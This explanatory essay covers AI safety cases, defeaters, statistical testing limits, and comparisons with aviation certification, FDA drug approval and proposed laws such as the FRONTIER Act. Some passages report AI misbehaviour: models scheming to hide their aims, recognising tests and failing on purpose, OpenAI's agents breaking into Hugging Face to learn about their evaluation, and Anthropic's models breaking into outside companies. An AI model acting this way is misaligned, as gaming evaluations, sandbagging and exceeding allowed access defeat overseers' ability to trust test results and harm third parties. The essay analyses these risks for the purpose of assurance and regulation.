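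Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, doubts that companies will produce rigorous safety cases. According to Mylius, Greenblatt argues that developers will struggle to make their models secure enough and to deal with "scheming", in which a model hides its real aims from them. Feakins and colleagues report a further objection, that writing safety cases is bad for the writers' thinking. Greenblatt would rather have companies collect evidence and publish reports on the risk. That seems sensible for the next few years, since a company that cannot honestly argue that its model is safe can still publish an honest estimate of the risk.

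The idea has a precedent in "risk cases", which reformers first designed to replace safety cases. Clymer and colleagues wanted reviewers to read a risk case alongside the safety case, as if putting the AI on trial. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. That decision is weak evidence about how risk cases would work for AI.

Bloomfield and Rushby also regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of assurance. They would keep the safety case but add "defeaters", which are recorded reasons why a claim might be false, each attached to the claim in question. The writers must refute each defeater or accept it as a remaining risk before they can finish the case. Refuted defeaters stay on file so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can see the answer.

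A developer might cite a model's failure in tests as evidence that it cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. One defeater, or reason to doubt this argument, is that the testers gave the model poor tools. Bloomfield and Rushby would ask how strongly the result favours the claim over its opposite. In a hypothetical case, a reviewer starts at even odds, a model without the ability would always fail, and a capable model with poor tools would fail 80% of the time. After the failure, the reviewer should be only about 56% confident in the claim (1 ÷ 1.8). If the testers refute the defeater by improving the tools until a capable model would fail just 5% of the time, the same result should make the reviewer about 95% confident (1 ÷ 1.05).

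Another defeater, that the model recognised the test and deliberately failed, is harder to refute. If nobody knows whether it did, the safety case is incomplete and the company still has to decide whether to go ahead. Somebody also has to think of each defeater and be willing to write it down, and staff with a launch date may not be willing.

### What the companies do now

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades AI companies in six areas. Anthropic came first overall and in five of the six, helped by its transparency, its governance and a comparatively established safety framework. OpenAI led the sixth area, risk assessment, because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, and Mistral came last. These grades are useful for comparing companies, but a company can come top without being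 safe enough. OpenAI's lead in risk assessment also came from more testing, which doesn't address the engineers' complaint that developers test a great deal but do too little to argue that their systems are safe.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind already referred to safety cases in their frameworks when OpenAI took them up in September 2026. The month before, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, and begun rewriting its safety rules. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making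 them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by the journalist 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. Once the training team has written its case, another employee looks for flaws in it, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must reply. This is close to a system of defeaters, with someone assigned to find them. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any of whom can veto the run. The company should also have a plan ready to pause every affected run immediately if a new security flaw undermines the case.

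By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes this as "defense in depth across the model lifecycle", with containment during research, monitoring inside the company and protection against misuse after release. Two of the engineers' criticisms therefore apply much less to OpenAI, because containment and monitoring are barriers outside the model and the argument for safety now begins during training. But by then the developer has made most of its design decisions. The September guidelines, as 卜 reports them, also include no systematic method of hazard analysis and set no tolerable level of risk, so Khlaaf's complaint about the missing number still applies.

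In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI also named four outside organisations in November that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will work under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. They are better placed than staff to write an unwelcome defeater. But under the September guidelines, OpenAI's executives hold the veto over a training run. The law seems to add little at that stage, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements, applies mainly to models the company has already released.

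## What certification and drug approval can offer AI

An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, and a drug company cannot sell a new medicine, until a government agency approves it. At OpenAI, by contrast, the company's own executives hold the veto over a training run. Before AI could have a similar system of outside approval, someone would have to decide exactly what the agency would approve.

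### What an aviation authority approves

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, according to Bloomfield and Rushby. It examines software as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft, because the hazards depend on how the software is used. A program that lowers an aircraft's nose, for example, is harmless until it controls an aircraft. Engineers do expect critical software to be well written and tested, but that doesn't make the aircraft safe, just as sound metal doesn't make a wing safe. Bloomfield and Rushby find that much of the discussion of AI assurance is about the quality of the AI component rather than the safety of the system that uses it.

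Khlaaf makes a similar point about type certification, in which an authority approves one vehicle design against set airworthiness requirements. There is no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle, which is one of her reasons for assessing a general-purpose model one use at a time. Bloomfield and Rushby would also leave most of the work to the companies that build applications, and they ask which general claims about a model would help those companies most.

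Engines complicate this argument, because the FAA certifies an engine design separately from the aircraft, and one design may power several types. But the certificate sets limits on things like temperature and rotation speed, and the aircraft's designers have to show that the engine stays within them. Nobody knows how to write equivalent limits for most of what a language model does. The best candidates are claims about dangers that depend little on the application, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon.

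European law already treats some of those dangers separately. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain that the EU's AI Act classes a system as "high-risk" mainly because of its intended use, such as judging job applicants. A general-purpose model can also pose "systemic risk" because of what it can do, which the law presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. Certifying applications one by one would not cover systemic risk.

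### Why learned behaviour is hard to check

The aviation software standard DO-178C requires developers to trace each requirement through the code to the tests. Kierans and colleagues recommend this kind of documentation for AI. Developers could record their decisions about data and training, but they could not trace requirements through the model itself, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training and nobody can say which requirement a given number serves.

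Khlaaf concedes that many of the usual software checks don't carry over to AI. One is static analysis, which searches a program's text for mistakes. A model's program mostly multiplies tables of numbers, and its text may be the same whether the model is good or bad. Another is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. An autopilot's specification might be to hold its altitude within 100 feet. Nobody has written a specification for good medical advice, and AI's new skill at finding proofs doesn't provide one.

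Testers of aircraft software also measure how much of the program their tests exercise. Many neural networks perform the same operations whatever the input, so testers can exercise the whole program with a few prompts and learn almost nothing.

The checks remain useful for the ordinary software around a model. Khlaaf cites a case in which an invalid number in the code caused uncontrolled acceleration.

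She also concedes that it is hard to determine a tolerable risk for AI, because the failures are of a new kind and may differ from one run to the next. This is slightly at odds with her later criticism of companies for not specifying a tolerable risk. The two positions are compatible if the difficulty is in predicting the failures, since a society can decide how many deaths to tolerate before anyone can predict how many there will be.

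Another obstacle is that an AI system's environment is unknown. A nuclear plant's design basis lists the worst events to plan for, but Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone could easily draw up a similar list for AI that covers enough of the possibilities.

### How much testing can show

Testers who cannot inspect a system's reasoning can still count its failures. Suppose it fails on a fraction p of demands. Its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, testers need enough failure-free trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

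(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), or about 3/p

The pressure vessel's trip may fail on no more than 0.05% of demands, so it needs about 6,000 trials without a failure. If it fails once, the testers need about 9,500 trials in all. A limit of 0.001%, the strict end of SIL 4, takes about 300,000 trials. The testers would have to fly the aircraft component, which should fail less than once in a billion flight hours, for three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby say that engineers can reach such rates only through very disciplined design and massive investment in assurance.

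These numbers are easier to reach for AI than for valves, because a language model can answer 6,000 questions in an afternoon, although somebody has to mark the answers. It is harder to make the trials independent and representative of real use. Suppose testers produce 6,000 cases for the hospital's dosing model by changing the names and numbers in 60 basic ones. If the model treats every version of a case alike, they have in effect run only 60 trials, and can claim only that it fails less than 5% of the time. If all the patients were adults, they have also learned very little about how well it doses children.

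Updating the model restarts the count of trials, unless its developer can show that the change doesn't affect safety. A company that updated its model every month would need another 300,000 trials each month to keep claiming the strictest level.

Hostile users cause a different problem because they choose their inputs. Random testing would almost never find a trick that works with one prompt in ten million, but once somebody has published it, an attacker can use it every time.

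The inference fails completely if a model recognises a test and behaves differently during it. The model could give the testers 300,000 perfect answers and still fail on every real demand. Models may also interfere with the test. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get information about the evaluation they were taking, and a good mark earned that way would not be evidence of safety.

### Narrower uses and separate guards

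Engineers would respond by narrowing the model's task. If the dosing model handles only adults at one hospital and forty common drugs, testers can draw cases from that hospital's records and know roughly what those cases represent. The engineers would then add a guard that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum for the patient's age and weight.

The guard also reduces the amount of testing needed. Suppose the hospital will tolerate one dangerous dose in 100,000 prescriptions. Testing the whole system against this limit would take 300,000 trials. But the hospital also meets this limit if the model proposes a dangerous dose less than once in 100 prescriptions and the guard misses fewer than one in 1,000 of those. Testing these two claims would take about 300 and 3,000 failure-free trials, although the testers could then be only about 90% sure that both are true.

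The 3,000 trials must use the sort of dangerous dose that the model proposes. If the clinic has entered weights in pounds, a guard that relies on the same weights will approve the double dose. The guard would need another source, such as the patient's last recorded weight, and a separate rule to catch a dose that is too low.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats it as reasonable to keep machine learning out of guards, because a guard needs more assurance than the component it checks and learned behaviour might make the guard unverifiable. Tight limits can, however, make the machine-learning component less effective.

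When a simple guard cannot check a system's work, such as the actions of an agent with free access to a computer network, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest instead comparing the system's answers with those of a second, independently developed system. They think this probably makes failures rarer, but that the reduction is hard to quantify because the two systems may fail together. Two language models trained on much the same text, for example, could easily make the same mistake.

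### How drug approval works

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve a new drug before a company can market it. In Phase 1 trials, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. In Phase 2 they try it on up to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In Phase 3 they usually compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients.

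The company and the FDA agree on "end points", the results that will count as success. A shrinking tumour, for instance, may stand in for longer survival. The FDA then weighs the benefits against the harms and approves the drug for a stated use. Doctors may prescribe it "off-label", for a use the FDA has not approved, but the company generally may not promote that use.

Drug trials, like valve tests, can miss rare failures. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. So the FDA keeps collecting reports of harm after a drug goes on sale, and searches health records for more. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after five years on the market, when a long trial showed it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

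### Whether a model is like a drug

The comparison with drug approval comes mainly from lawyers, policy scholars and people in the AI industry. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) lists supporters including Andrew Tutt, a lawyer who proposed an "FDA for algorithms", and two researchers writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. It also includes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, because he asked Congress to license the most capable models. Safety engineers have tended to compare AI with nuclear plants and aircraft instead, although Bloomfield and Rushby borrow the term "off-label" for the imaginative ways people use a system.

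One advantage of drug approval over aircraft certification is that regulators can approve a drug without knowing how it works. Trials have shown that lithium steadies patients' moods, though nobody fully understands how. The AI Now Institute says that drugs were once as mysterious as AI models, and that companies learned how they worked partly because the FDA demanded evidence. A similar demand might push AI developers to study their models harder.

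But trials of a drug whose mechanism is unknown are convincing because every tablet is the same. An AI system changes with every update, and its data can change even when the model does not. A drug also has a stated use. The AI Now Institute points out that makers of general-purpose systems rarely make a claim specific enough to test, which leaves no basis for choosing a trial's end point. If an agency approved a chatbot for drafting letters, most of its use would be off-label, with no doctor taking responsibility for it.

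A patient who takes a drug usually gets both the benefit and the side effects. With AI, an employer may benefit from a program that rejects job applicants, while the applicants suffer from its mistakes. Doctors and insurers can also refuse to prescribe or cover a drug that the FDA should not have approved, but AI has few such intermediaries. Even the FDA has less power once a drug is on sale, according to the AI Now Institute, and an AI regulator would first have to find out where people were using the system.

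Approval at the point of sale would have come too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, as would a safety case written for release. The FDA's rules for drug trials are a better parallel for this case. A company generally has to submit its plans and wait 30 days before it first gives an experimental drug to people, and the agency can stop the trial. The AI equivalent would be getting permission before running a risky experiment, such as testing a model's hacking skills on a machine with a route to the internet.

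The AI Now Institute concludes that FDA-style approval fits AI applications much better than the models underneath them. For the models, it suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system, and requiring at least clear documentation of each model and its training data. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for government approval of frontier models themselves, after some preparatory steps. It also notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024. Each device has a stated medical purpose, so these approvals support the AI Now Institute's conclusion better than they support the case for approving general models.

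### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

Approval is unreliable if the checks behind it are weak. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX with a new program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pointing too steeply upwards. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would correct it within seconds. False readings triggered MCAS on flights in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

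In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. A congressional investigation reported this in 2020 and found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. It has long delegated work this way because manufacturers have far more specialists than it does.

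The hazard analysis went wrong first, and the FAA was badly placed to notice because it relied on the manufacturer. An AI regulator would face the same pressure to delegate, because many of the people who best understand a frontier model work for the company that made it. The FAA could at least ground the aircraft afterwards, which it did for 20 months.

### Proposals for approval and outside checks

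In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said that AI models should be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June is much less demanding. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The scheme is voluntary and, according to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, creates no licence or approval requirement.

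A bill called the FRONTIER Act would go further. Its sponsors include Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and it went to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization" to keep assessing their safety frameworks and safeguards. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding.

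This power is more like grounding an aircraft than certifying one. A developer could release a model without anyone's approval, and if it challenged a suspension, the Secretary would have to justify the order, whereas a drug company has to prove its own case. But because the power covers models still in development, it could address dangers that approval at the point of sale would miss.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a model's anticipated benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This standard resembles the FDA's test more than an engineer's risk threshold, and large benefits could justify a great deal of risk. A model expected to produce $100 billion of benefits a year could pass despite a 5% yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss would be $50 billion a year. An engineer who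 capped the yearly chance of such a disaster below 5% would reject the model whatever its benefits.

The government would license a verifier only if it found the verifier's methods good enough to ensure that the models it assesses meet the standard. Bloomfield and Rushby say that red teaming and similar tests deliver "very low confidence", so an official who applied this requirement honestly might struggle to license any verifier. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had assessed fell short of the standard, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to make the recommended corrections. This would give the verifier a reason to be strict with the company that hired it.

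In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) support the bill because the public now depends on companies to report their own failures. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. A contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. A verifier with access to the same records might have found the break-ins sooner, but Anthropic had those records all along and hadn't noticed.

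Some researchers would give government a larger role in the testing. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems. In aviation, public bodies help design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies check the auditors. The FRONTIER Act is closer to the radio system. Stein and colleagues recommend direct public involvement in safety-critical tests of AI models, which might require hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States. They did not measure how well the nine systems work, and in the case of the 737 MAX, heavy public involvement still left a crucial judgement to the manufacturer.

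Senate negotiators have reportedly drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Cato Institute (2026), which favours limited government, warns that an FDA for AI would probably punish companies that were out of political favour. The danger is greater when officials must rely on judgement, as they would if the standard were only that benefits outweigh risks. A published numerical limit would give them less discretion, but they would still need a credible way to measure a model against it.

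Kierans and colleagues propose rewarding certification instead of requiring it. AI developers that earned a federal certificate would have their liability capped. The idea comes from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the American nuclear industry must pay after an accident. The cap might attract companies that would fight a compulsory scheme, but certified developers would have less financial reason to prevent disasters that cost more than the cap.
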